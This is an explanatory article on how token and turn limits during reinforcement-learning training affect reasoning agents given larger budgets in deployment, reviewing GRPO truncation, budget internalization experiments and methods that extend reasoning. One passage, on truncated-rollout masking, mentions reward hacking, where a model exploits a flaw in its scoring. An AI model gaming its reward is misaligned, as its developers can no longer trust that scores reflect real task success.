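# Giving deployed AI agents more resources than they were trained with

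## Training budgets, deployment budgets and what counts as extrapolation

A language-model agent works on a task by repeatedly running a large language model, carrying out the actions the model proposes and feeding the results back into it. Developers train these models under limits on how long an answer may run, how many steps a task may take and which tools are available. Whoever deploys the agent sets new limits, often looser ones. A coding agent trained with 60 steps per task might get 150 in deployment, or a dollar budget with no step limit. The extra resources can improve the agent's work, go unused or make the work worse.

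### How an agent runs

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. It first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model receives the prompt as tokens, units of text that are on average a little shorter than an English word, and generates its response one token at a time. The response is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it is a tool request, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and runs the model again. The loop repeats until a response contains no tool request.

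Each pass sends the whole history back through the model, so the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a context window, the most tokens it can handle in one call (input and output together), and a few hundred tool calls can fill it. Codex handles this with context compaction. Past a certain threshold, it replaces the record of the run with a shorter version and continues from there. Compaction loses information, and Anthropic warns in the documentation for its agent software that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive it.

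The growing prompt also makes token counts ambiguous. If an agent's history grows by 1,000 tokens with each of 100 calls, its context never exceeds 100,000 tokens, but the inputs to those calls add up to about five million. The run needs a limit of 100,000 tokens if the limit applies to context length, or about five million if it applies to total input. Comparing an agent's limits in training and deployment therefore requires counting tokens the same way for both.

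### Where the limits enter

Many of today's models learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts problems that a program can mark right or wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which presents an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says this training requires hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power.

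*Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical training recipe. The model makes eight attempts, called rollouts, at each mathematics question. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in its group of eight, then adjusts the model to make the better rollouts more likely. Rollouts also have a maximum length, and one that reaches it without an answer is truncated and earns 0, however promising it looked. The cap is mainly there to limit training compute, which can grow with the square of the length.

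Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, write the same arrangement as an optimisation under a constraint:

maximise E[r(y, z)] subject to |z| ≤ H_train

Here z is the rollout, |z| is its length in tokens, y is the correct answer and r is the reward. The training budget, H_train, is the most of a resource the agent could use on one task during training. At test time, H_test replaces H_train. The deployment budget is the corresponding limit for a deployed agent.

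Training budgets limit an agent's steps as well as its tokens. Steps are often counted in turns, each a single pass through the agent's loop. Tests don't always allow more turns than training did. For example, the web-research agent in *Long-MDR* (2026) had 25 turns of tool use per task at the start of training, then 50, then 75, but its main benchmark scores come from runs with at most 50. Those scores don't measure extrapolation in the number of turns, because the agent had already trained with more.

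In deployment, the harness sets the limits. Anthropic's software lets a developer cap the number of turns and the spending in dollars, set how much reasoning goes into each response, and choose which tools may run without a person's approval. In one of its worked examples, an agent fixes a bug in four turns. It runs the tests in the first, reads the files in the second, edits the code and tests again in the third, and reports in the fourth. A cap of two turns would have ended that run before the edit. If the developer sets no cap, the loop continues until the model stops requesting tools. The last response can push spending over the dollar cap, because the software adds up the cost after each response arrives.

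### Three kinds of resource

"Raising the limits" can mean quite different things, depending on what does the spending.

| Kind of resource | Examples | Effect of allowing more |
|---|---|---|
| The model spends it | Reasoning tokens, steps, context | One attempt can go further |
| The harness spends it | Repeated attempts, parallel copies of the agent | The task gets more attempts |
| It widens what the agent can do (an affordance) | Tools, permissions, money, internet access | New actions become possible |

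Test-time compute is the computation spent on a task after training has ended. Serial compute lengthens a single attempt through more reasoning, steps or context, and parallel compute is spent on several separate attempts. According to *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), one long attempt leaves room to explore and repair mistakes, while several shorter attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

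Giving an agent twice the steps lets it do more of what it could already do, but giving it a new affordance, such as a payment card, lets it do things that may have had no counterpart in its training. Without the card, it could not buy anything, however many extra tokens it had. There is also no natural way to express an affordance such as internet access as a multiple of what the agent had before.

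A dollar cap on running the model limits compute, whereas dollars the agent may spend on goods and services are an affordance. Copies of an agent are also hard to classify. A harness can launch ten copies and take the most common answer even if the model has learned nothing about working in a group. But a model can also learn in training to hand parts of a job to other agents, and then copies are a resource the model itself uses. Anthropic's dollar cap counts the costs of such subagents toward the same total.

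### Compute extrapolation

Wu and colleagues use the maximum budget in training as the reference point for whether a model benefits from extra resources. They count a model as able to extrapolate if it performs better at a larger test budget, H_test, than at the training maximum, H_train. They trained their own small model with a budget of 16,000 tokens, and its accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition rose from 40% at that budget to nearly 70% at 512,000 tokens, 32 times as many.

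In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) uses the term compute extrapolation for a model's continued improvement with more compute than it used in training. Tillman argues that the most compute used on any training task is a bad reference point for measuring this. If every task in a training run uses 10^17 floating-point operations (FLOPs, the elementary arithmetic of computing) and the finished model keeps improving up to 10^21, it extrapolates by a factor of 10,000. If the same run also included a single task that used 10^21 FLOPs, there would be no extrapolation relative to the maximum, though the model could hardly have learned much from one task.

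Tillman instead measures from N, the amount of compute per task such that 99% of all training compute went to tasks using no more than N each. If the same method keeps improving performance at 10 or 1,000 times N, it shows compute extrapolation. Tillman would also accept 98% or 99.9% as the threshold, as long as nearly all the learning happened below N.

Because the 99% refers to compute and not to the number of tasks, an outlier's effect on N depends on the size of the run. One task at 10^21 FLOPs uses as much compute as 10,000 ordinary ones, so it falls within the disregarded 1% only if the run contains at least 990,000 ordinary tasks. In a run of 100,000 tasks, the outlier would use about 9% of the compute and raise N to 10^21, although the model would have learned no more from it. Tillman's fix therefore works for very large runs or mild outliers, but in a small run with one enormous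 task it has the same problem as using the maximum.

N also differs from the training budget because it reflects how much the model used, not how much it was allowed to use. If rollouts could run to 64,000 tokens but nearly all the compute went to rollouts of under 10,000, N is near 10,000. A gain at 40,000 tokens then counts as compute extrapolation, even though 40,000 is within the training budget.

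Tillman proposes two measures of how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If gains continue until the agent uses 20 times N and then end, the ceiling is 20. The slope compares the gains beyond N with what the earlier trend would have predicted. Let f be a curve fitted to performance at budgets below N, and C the compute used at some point above it. The slope is the number p in

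performance = f(N) + p[f(C) − f(N)]

Suppose the curve gives 50% at N and predicts 70% at 100 times N, but the agent actually scores 60% there. The predicted gain is 20 points and the actual gain is 10, so p = 0.5. A value of 1 would mean that the old trend continues unchanged, 0 that the extra compute doesn't improve performance, and a negative value that performance has dropped below its level at N. Each value of p applies to one particular C, so p can shrink as the budget grows, and Tillman expects that it usually will.

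Tillman concedes that noise makes the ceiling hard to locate precisely. The slope depends on a guess about how the curve f would have continued beyond N, and several curves may fit the data below N about equally well. If another curve in the invented example had predicted 62% at 100 times N, the same score of 60% would give a slope of about 0.83. Both measures also require knowing N, which outsiders rarely do. Tillman suspects this is one reason few people draw the distinction, even though, on his reading, laboratories began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year.

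### Reading a curve of performance against budget

As the budget grows, performance can keep rising, level off (a plateau) or fall (a collapse). These can be hard to tell apart, partly because the test itself can produce the curve's shape. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out that an apparent plateau may come from a cap on turns or a time limit that stops the agent before it has used all its tokens. AISI also notes that a curve still rising when the test ends gives only a lower bound on what the agent can do. Some tests cannot show a collapse. In one of McFadyen and colleagues' conditions, the agent learns whether each submission is correct, and the run ends at the first correct one. A success therefore counts at every larger budget, so the cumulative score cannot fall.

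An agent may also leave much of its budget unused. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) allowed search agents up to four turns of tool calls by default, and the agents averaged between one and three. The gap can be far wider: a small model that Zavidnyi and colleagues had trained under an 8,000-token cap used only about 6,200 tokens on average when offered 64,000. If a chart plots performance against the budget offered, an agent that stops early looks the same as one that keeps working without improving. Telling them apart requires a record of the budget used. The remedies differ, because the agent that stops early might still benefit if something made it continue.

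Studies of large budgets also differ in whether their results are known to exceed the training budget or only the usual test budget. Wu and colleagues, Zavidnyi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues trained their own models, so they know the training budget and can tell when a run exceeds it. McFadyen and colleagues tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on software, mathematics and medicine benchmarks with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, between ten and a thousand times the usual test budget. On several of the benchmarks, performance kept improving well beyond the usual budget. But that budget is only a convention among testers, and a developer may well have trained a model with far more than, for example, the 16,000 tokens usual on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. A gain beyond the usual test budget shows that the budget was too low to measure the model's best performance.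 The gain could be compute extrapolation, or the model could still be working within the range of budgets used in training.

A model can score lower than another at a large budget even if its own score never fell as the budget grew. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B with an 8,000-token cap, then tested it on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It scored 50.4% with 8,000 tokens and 56.5% with 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000. Before this training, the same model scored only 9.2% with 8,000 tokens, because it usually ran out of tokens before giving an answer, but it reached 78.8% with 64,000, 22 points above the trained model. The researchers attribute the trained model's plateau to budget internalization, a learned tendency to stop using, or benefiting from, budget beyond the training limit. An operator who can allow 64,000 tokens per problem would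 therefore do better with the model as it was before this training.

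## How a limit on answer length during training changes the model

Scoring truncated rollouts as failures makes long reasoning less likely, even on problems that need it. This is the most likely source of budget internalization, although the experiments show that the zero score doesn't fully explain it.

### How GRPO scores a truncated rollout

Much RLVR training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older algorithm it simplifies, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network called a value model, which predicts the eventual reward from a partial answer. GRPO does without one and relies on comparing the rollouts in a group:

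1. The model generates a group of rollouts for one question. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, with at most 1,024 tokens per rollout.
2. A checker gives each rollout its reward r, which is 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm standardises the rewards within the group: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation. A is the rollout's advantage.
4. The algorithm updates the model so that tokens from rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and tokens from rollouts with negative advantages become less likely. A clipping rule keeps any one update small.

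Suppose two rollouts in a group of eight finish with the right answer and six hit the cap. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the finished rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 and the unfinished ones get −0.58. GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to all its tokens, so training makes every step of the unfinished rollouts less likely, including the sound ones. If four of the six would have reached the right answer with another 2,000 tokens, then under a cap that allowed this, six of the eight rollouts would have received a reward of 1, and those four would have had an advantage of +0.58 instead of −0.58.

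If all eight rollouts hit the cap, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) proves this for rollouts that contain a single problem. It avoids this by putting several problems into each rollout, so that answers completed before the cutoff still count. With one problem per rollout, a cap therefore discourages long reasoning mainly on questions that the model only sometimes finishes in time.

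How tight a cap is depends on the model and the question. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) divides the cap by the average number of tokens the model needs to reach a correct solution. In the paper's experiments, learning was most efficient when this ratio was between 1.5 and 2. When the ratio is far below 1, successful rollouts become too rare to learn from. The paper's reward is higher for earlier solutions, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary 0-or-1 scoring.

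Under a cap, the average reward on a question is the product of two probabilities:

P(finishing in time) × P(being right, given that the rollout finished)

Training under a length cap can raise the share of responses that finish or the accuracy of those that do. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained under an 8,000-token cap, which about 40% of its responses hit at the start. For the first 100 training steps, its accuracy rose mainly because more responses finished, while accuracy among the finished responses fell sharply. That fall doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning got worse, since responses to harder questions may have begun to finish too. The finished responses started to improve only after those 100 steps. The model in *PAEC* (2026) also adapted to its cap of 3,072 tokens, which about a tenth of its responses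 exceeded at first and fewer did later.

### Three small models under fixed caps

Finishing sooner helps when the budget is tight. In November 2026, Zavidnyi and colleagues at the software company JetBrains measured how much it hurts when the budget is larger. They gave three small reasoning models further GRPO training on DeepScaleR, a set of competition math problems. The caps were 4,000 and 8,000 tokens for Qwen3.5-4B, and 1,000 and 2,000 for Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, which were short enough that the models usually ran out of tokens. They trained each of the six combinations of model and cap three times with different random seeds, for 300 steps per run.

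The models answered each of 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 three times. The largest test budget was 64,000 tokens for Qwen and 16,000 for the others. In the table, "before" is the base model (the released reasoning model without the extra training), and "after" is the average over the three seeds.

| Model and training cap | Accuracy at the cap, before → after | Accuracy at the largest budget, before → after | Mean tokens used at the largest budget, before → after |
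|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4,000 | 1.1% → 35.9% | 78.3% → 48.1% | 27,300 → 5,000 |
| Qwen, 8,000 | 7.8% → 50.2% | 78.3% → 53.7% | 27,300 → 6,200 |
| Gemma, 1,000 | 0.0% → 10.9% | 41.1% → 16.3% | 6,900 → 1,100 |
| Gemma, 2,000 | 1.1% → 15.9% | 41.1% → 20.6% | 6,900 → 1,900 |
| Nemotron, 1,000 | 3.3% → 26.7% | 59.4% → 34.1% | 6,100 → 1,000 |
| Nemotron, 2,000 | 23.3% → 35.9% | 59.4% → 46.3% | 6,100 → 2,000 |

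Qwen trained with the 4,000-token cap beats its base model by 34.8 points when tested with a 4,000-token limit, but trails it by 30.2 points with a 64,000-token limit. It uses about 5,000 tokens per problem, while the base model uses 27,000. The same reversal occurs in all 18 runs.

The trained model's accuracy rose from 35.9% at 4,000 tokens, its cap during training, to 44.3% at 8,000 and 47.6% at 16,000, then levelled off at 48.1% at both 32,000 and 64,000. It presumably gained these 12 points because answers that had slightly overrun 4,000 tokens now had room to finish. The base model was still behind at 16,000 tokens, with 38.9%, but well ahead at 32,000, with 65.6%. An operator limited to 16,000 tokens per problem would therefore do better with the trained model.

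The plateau occurs beyond the limit used in this extra training. It's unclear whether the base model's improvement also occurs beyond its training limit, because the study doesn't establish what limits Qwen's developers used when they first trained it. That training may already have covered answers as long as 64,000 tokens.

The same pattern appeared with a different training set, Reasoning Gym, which contains 104 kinds of automatically generated puzzles. Qwen trained with a 4,000-token cap gained 31.1 AIME points at 4,000 tokens but trailed by 25.0 at 64,000. Nemotron trained with a 2,000-token cap gained only 0.6 points at 2,000 tokens and trailed by 10.6 at 16,000.

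The mathematics training did less damage on other subjects. The researchers also tested the DeepScaleR-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench, which contains programming problems. With 64,000 tokens, the 4,000-cap Qwen trailed its base model by about 9 points on each. The 8,000-cap version trailed by only 2.2 points on GPQA and 1.0 on LiveCodeBench, and it used 4,600 tokens instead of 11,200 on GPQA and 8,300 instead of 38,300 on LiveCodeBench. Nemotron beat its base model on GPQA at 64,000 tokens, by 1.0 or 4.0 points depending on the cap. For many uses, the tokens saved by the 8,000-cap Qwen would be worth its small loss in accuracy.

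However, the LiveCodeBench figure for Qwen makes the capped training look better than it should, because the base model had not finished 45% of its responses at 64,000 tokens, and each of those counted as wrong. When the researchers made the base model stop and answer at that point, its score rose from 44.4% to 54.3%, about 11 points above the model trained with the 8,000-token cap.

The evidence comes from models with four to five billion active parameters, by the researchers' count, and mostly from mathematics problems. Only the comparison in the table used three random seeds. The Reasoning Gym, science and coding results and the experiments below rest on one training run each. Nobody outside the large laboratories knows whether frontier models were trained under caps this tight relative to the length of reasoning they needed.

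### Finishing in time and reasoning in fewer tokens

To see how much of the gain at small budgets comes simply from finishing, Zavidnyi and colleagues applied budget forcing to the base Qwen model. If the model reached the limit without an answer, they inserted the marker that ends its reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer, and gave it a short extra allowance to finish. They compared its score with that of ordinary runs given the same total allowance.

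At the 4,000-token setting, forcing an answer raised the base model's score from 0.6% to 9.4% on AIME, from 4.0% to 60.3% on GPQA and from 5.3% to 19.8% on LiveCodeBench. The model trained with the 4,000-token cap scored 35.9%, 67.2% and 31.0% on the same tests. Forcing an answer therefore recovers about a quarter of the training gain on AIME, roughly half on LiveCodeBench and nearly nine-tenths on GPQA. GPQA offers four options per question, so a forced guess is right a quarter of the time, whereas guessing almost never works on AIME. Still, most of the apparent improvement in science reasoning on GPQA was the ability to stop and answer. On AIME, training also led the model to reach correct answers in far fewer tokens than before.

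To test whether early stopping was the whole problem at large budgets, the researchers removed the final answer from the 4,000-cap model's reasoning, added the word "Wait" and had the model continue, up to four times under a 64,000-token limit. Accuracy at 64,000 tokens didn't change on AIME, and rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. They conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself, so delaying the stop was not enough to restore scaling.

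That conclusion is plausible, but the test is weak. The four interventions together added only about 2,600 tokens per problem, which leaves the model about 20,000 short of what its base model uses on AIME. In the published example, the continued text repeatedly checks an answer of 25 and gets 25 each time. The experiment shows that a simple prompt does not bring back long, productive exploration, but it can't show what the model would do with 20,000 tokens of such exploration.

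Telling the model its budget during training did not prevent the drop in accuracy either. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen under a 4,000-token cap with a sentence stating that budget, then tested it with room for 64,000 tokens. Removing the sentence at test time raised the average answer length from 2,500 tokens to 5,600 and accuracy from 38.3% to 52.2%, still below the base model's 76.1%. A base model that had never trained with such a sentence shortened its answers only from 27,300 tokens to 23,400 when given one. Training across many different budgets might do better, but this experiment used only one at a time.

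### What causes the plateau

Zavidnyi and colleagues then repeated the 8,000-token training of Qwen3.5-4B, changing one part of the recipe at a time. They also tried replacing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions. The table gives AIME accuracy, averaged over 16 answers per problem. Most of the 95% confidence intervals extend about 10 points either way, so small differences between rows could be due to chance.

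| Training | With 8,000 tokens | With 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Standard GRPO | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | 20.7% | 72.0% |
| Harder problems (Nemotron-RL-Math-v2) | 43.3% | 54.6% |
| Truncated rollouts masked | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Extra penalty near the cap | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Truncated rollouts made to answer | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| No length normalisation | 48.4% | 55.6% |
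| Weak KL penalty | 47.1% | 56.2% |
| Strong KL penalty | 32.4% | 70.1% |
| Fine-tuning on naturally short solutions | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on artificially cut solutions | 18.5% | 40.4% |

One possible cause was GRPO's length normalisation, which averages each rollout's update over its length. This strengthens the push toward short correct answers and weakens the push against long wrong ones. Dividing by the fixed length cap instead removes this bias, but it barely changed the results, so length normalisation is not the cause, at least in this setting.

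The zero score for truncated rollouts looks like a more likely cause of the plateau. Making the scoring harsher, with an extra penalty that grew over the last 512 tokens before the cap, did lower accuracy at both budgets. But masking truncated rollouts, which removes them from the update, left most of the deficit in place, so the penalty for running over the cap doesn't fully explain the plateau. Even with masking, only correct answers that fit within 8,000 tokens earned a reward.

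Masking also creates a problem, because training lowers the probability of a wrong answer's tokens if the answer finishes in time but not if it runs over the limit. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes a version of masking in which accuracy rose among finished responses, but more and more responses hit the limit and overall training accuracy fell. The report compares this to reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), which trained coding models, masking every truncated response made answers grow quickly, and performance peaked early and then declined.

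Other work suggests that the value of masking depends on the cap. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports substantial benefits at 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 masking mostly removed unproductive responses and made the model's answers longer. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that at a training cap of 32,000 tokens, a model did better without masking. The model trained without masking kept its lead when allowed 64,000 tokens at test time, even though its answers were shorter. A response that exceeds a generous cap is probably unproductive, so a score of zero is fair.

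In one variant, Zavidnyi and colleagues closed the reasoning when a training rollout reached the cap and gave the model up to 120 more tokens to answer, so that a long rollout could still earn a reward. This almost removed the deficit at 64,000 tokens, but it also removed the gain at 8,000. The gain probably vanished because the model no longer had to finish by itself in training, yet still got no help at test time. The result indicates that the pressure to finish produced both the gain and the deficit.

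A KL penalty discourages the model from shifting its token probabilities away from the base model's. With a strong penalty, the model kept more of its accuracy at 64,000 tokens than with standard GRPO, but scored 18 points lower at 8,000. The penalty limits both helpful and harmful changes, so this result is little help in identifying which part of the training causes the loss at 64,000 tokens.

The size of the deficit also depended on the training problems. At 8,000 tokens, the base model failed to finish 24% of its responses on GSM8K, 79% on DeepScaleR and 99% on Nemotron-RL-Math-v2. The corresponding deficits at 64,000 tokens were 6.8, 22.3 and 24.2 points. This fits the idea that frequent truncation causes the plateau. But GSM8K is also much easier, and the model learns less from GRPO when nearly every finished rollout is right, so the smaller deficit on GSM8K may partly reflect less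 learning.

The two fine-tuning runs both used the model's own correct solutions, none with more than about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. One set contained solutions that had ended by themselves. For the other, the researchers took longer solutions, cut the reasoning at 4,096 tokens, made the model answer and kept the cases where it was right. Training on the naturally short solutions did not reduce accuracy at 64,000 tokens, but training on the cut ones lowered it to 40.4%, below any of the GRPO runs. Budget internalization can therefore happen without reinforcement learning, though short examples alone are not enough to cause it. The model appears to have learned from the cut solutions to answer in the middle of its reasoning. However, solutions that end early probably come from easier problems, so the two sets may differ in more than how they end.

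No variant kept both the full gain at 8,000 tokens and the base model's accuracy at 64,000. The experiments also can't show whether the model represents the cap internally or whether training on short successes has only shifted the lengths it tends to produce.

### A short cap that did no lasting harm

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* is the main evidence that this loss is avoidable. After the first stage of training, which capped responses at 8,000 tokens, the Skywork model's AIME accuracy with 32,000 tokens was about the same as before, though its average response had shrunk from 12,500 tokens to 5,400. When the developers raised the cap in later stages, both response length and accuracy rose. In a separate comparison, a run whose cap was raised from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens reached about 60% on AIME 2024, the same as a run capped at 16,000 throughout.

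The difference may be due to how tight the cap was. At the start of training, it cut off about 40% of the Skywork model's responses, but 79% of Qwen's on DeepScaleR. If so, one can learn little from a cap's length in tokens without knowing how long the model would have reasoned without it. This is a guess, because the two studies also used different models, data and versions of GRPO. The later stages show only that a model can recover with more training under a higher cap, and an operator who raises the limit on a finished model does not retrain it.

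### Time limits in classical reinforcement learning

Researchers who train simulated robots met a similar problem long before reasoning models existed. They usually stop each practice episode after a fixed number of steps to save time and vary the starting positions. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) showed that the learning algorithm must distinguish a timeout from a true ending.

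Many such algorithms learn the value v of each state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on. After the agent earns a reward r and moves to a new state s′, the algorithm adjusts its estimate for the old state toward

r + γv(s′)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping. If the robot falls over and the episode truly ends, no further reward can follow and the target is just r. A common mistake is to use r alone at a timeout as well. The algorithm then learns that a robot in mid-stride has no future. The correction is to keep the term γv(s′) at timeouts and drop it only at true endings.

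Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a small grid. One corner is worth 50 points and the opposite corner 20, each move loses 1 point, and training episodes last three steps. An agent that treated timeouts as endings always headed for the nearest goal. With the correction, it learned to head for the 50-point goal even from far away. They also trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of 200 steps. When they bootstrapped past the timeout, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, 5,000 times the training limit.

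How training should treat a time limit depends on whether the limit is part of the task. If it is, the agent should know how much time remains. A hopping robot that knew how many of its 300 steps were left learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, which maximised its distance but would have made it fall if the episode had continued. Scoring a language model's unfinished answer as zero is correct if the same cap will apply in deployment, but if the deployment budget is larger, it repeats the mistake of treating a timeout as a true ending.

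GRPO can't directly apply the robot researchers' correction, bootstrapping, because it has no value model to estimate the reward an unfinished answer would eventually receive. Bootstrapping also requires reliable estimates, which are harder to make for reasoning because a mathematics answer receives its only reward at the end, whereas a hopping robot receives rewards as it moves.

*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, brings back the value model. The model generates answers in windows of 8,000 tokens. If an answer is unfinished at the end of a window, the algorithm uses the predicted value at that point instead of a zero, and the model continues the answer in the next round of training. The value model learns only from finished answers. On AIME 2024, the method reached 62%, matching ordinary PPO with long responses in 60% less time. However, ByteDance's aim was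 faster training, and answers still have a hard limit of 24,000 tokens. An answer that reaches this limit without a result gets a reward of zero, so the model may face the same pressure to finish at a greater length.

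## Training methods that let reasoning improve beyond the training budget

Ordinary training rarely produces a model that keeps improving past its training budget. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, tested ten open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2025. Accuracy generally rose up to about 16,000 tokens, then barely rose between 16,000 and 32,000, which the researchers put at 1.5 to 2 times the models' training budgets. To measure accuracy at smaller budgets, they cut short answers of up to about 32,000 tokens rather than running the models separately at each budget, so the curve for a model that usually finishes by 12,000 tokens is flat beyond that point.

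Researchers have tried two ways to get reasoning to keep improving beyond the training budget. One is to change what the model learns about long reasoning, so that its reasoning stays productive at lengths it never trained on. The other is to divide a long run into stretches no longer than those in training.

### Learning to search within one answer

Setlur and colleagues want the model to use a long answer as a search, in which it proposes a solution, checks it and tries again. This only works if the model is better at checking answers than at finding them. In their simplified account, each attempt fails with probability p, and the model always recognises a correct answer. After k independent attempts, the probability that all have failed is

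p^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds 88% of the time. A model that can't check its attempts can't reliably pick out a successful one to submit, so it can only improve by making better first guesses.

The researchers tested this with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. In the game Countdown, the player combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. A correct equation is hard to find but easy to check. Models trained with budgets of 512 or 1,024 tokens kept improving at 8 to 16 times those budgets. Multiplying five-digit numbers is different, because checking the result is about as hard as computing it. On that task, 16 times the training budget improved accuracy by at most 2%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on worked multiplications with many intermediate checks, reinforcement learning did produce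 a model that kept improving beyond its training budget. Those examples came from a stronger model and may also have taught better multiplication, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

The second ingredient is the negative gradient, the part of the training update that makes wrong answers less likely. It also lowers the probability of the token that ends the answer, so the model is more likely to continue, for example with "Wait" and another check. If the extra check leads to a correct answer, the reward reinforces the habit. When Setlur and colleagues removed the negative gradient and kept the updates from correct answers, answer length and the number of attempts per answer stopped growing on Countdown. On mathematics problems, the model was more likely without the negative gradient to repeat itself when it ran past its training budget.

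Negative gradients can lengthen reasoning, but those from truncated rollouts shorten it, which is why training under a tight cap shortens answers. When the model ends a wrong answer itself, the update makes ending less likely. An answer cut off by the cap has no end token to discourage, so the update only makes the long reasoning less likely. The net effect on length should therefore depend on how many wrong answers finish within the cap.

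This is why the third ingredient is a curriculum that raises problem difficulty and training budget together. Setlur and colleagues first trained separate models on easy mathematics problems with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The 4,000-token model was the best at 4,000 tokens but did not improve when its test budget rose from 8,000 to 32,000. The model trained at 8,000 tokens beat the one trained at 16,000 when both had 16,000 at test time. The researchers attribute this to the noisier updates that come with long rollouts. Training with a long budget from the start isn't always worse, however. Skywork's run at 16,000 tokens throughout did as well as the run that started at 8,000.

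The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. With an 8,000-token training budget, a model trained on easy, medium and hard problems scored 58.9% on a mixed test at 8,000 tokens, while one trained only on easy problems scored 54.3%. But the model trained only on easy problems did best on AIME 2025 at 32,000 tokens, even though AIME problems resemble the hard ones. Working on hard problems under a short cap had trained the other models to cut long searches short.

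The e3 recipe therefore trains on easy problems at 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard ones at 16,000. To choose a budget B for each stage, the researchers look for the smallest reasonable one that satisfies

accuracy(2B) ≤ 1.2 × accuracy(B)

Suppose a model scores 30% with 4,000 tokens, 40% with 8,000 and 46% with 16,000. Doubling from 4,000 multiplies accuracy by 1.33, so 4,000 is too small. Doubling from 8,000 multiplies it by 1.15, so the rule gives 8,000.

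The recipe raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 43.8% on AIME 2025 and from 22.2% to 24.7% on HMMT 2025, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. The model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice its known training budget, and improved more than when the researchers forced it to continue by adding "Wait". The evidence for their claim that it discovers new solutions is weak. When a problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is right, the lead over the original model shrinks to 2.0 points on AIME and 1.2 on HMMT. Most of the gain seems to come from more reliably finding solutions the model could already find occasionally. The main obstacle to further improvement was that, beyond a certain length, the model tended to repeat earlier parts of its reasoning.

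### Rewarding progress along the way

A reward for the final answer gives the same credit to every part of a successful rollout, including parts that contributed nothing. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, add a reward for progress. They divide the reasoning into segments at phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". To measure a segment's progress, they interrupt the model before and after it, make it answer immediately, and compare how often those answers are right:

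progress = P(right, if stopped after the segment) − P(right, if stopped before it)

If forced answers are right 20% of the time before a segment and 45% after it, the segment's progress is 0.25. The training reward is the usual 1 or 0 for the final answer plus a multiple of the progress. A segment can earn credit without containing a correct answer, as long as it makes one more likely.

The idea comes from regret, a measure of how far a learner falls short of the best possible strategy over time. Here, regret is the gap between the best achievable chance of success and the model's own, summed over all segments so far. A model with low regret gets close to the right answer early and keeps improving, so it should do well wherever the budget ends. Nobody knows the best achievable chance on a given problem, so Qu and colleagues can't train on regret directly and reward progress instead.

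The gains within the training budget were small. Starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, also called DeepScaleR, the method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.5% to 55.9%, compared with 55.0% for standard GRPO. The researchers describe such gains as two to three times as large as GRPO's, which is true but makes the differences sound bigger than they are.

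The extrapolation test forced the models to continue two, four, six and eight times, up to 32,768 tokens, compared with a reported training budget of 16,000. The models trained with the progress reward had the lowest regret per token of budget at every budget size, both within and beyond 16,000 tokens.

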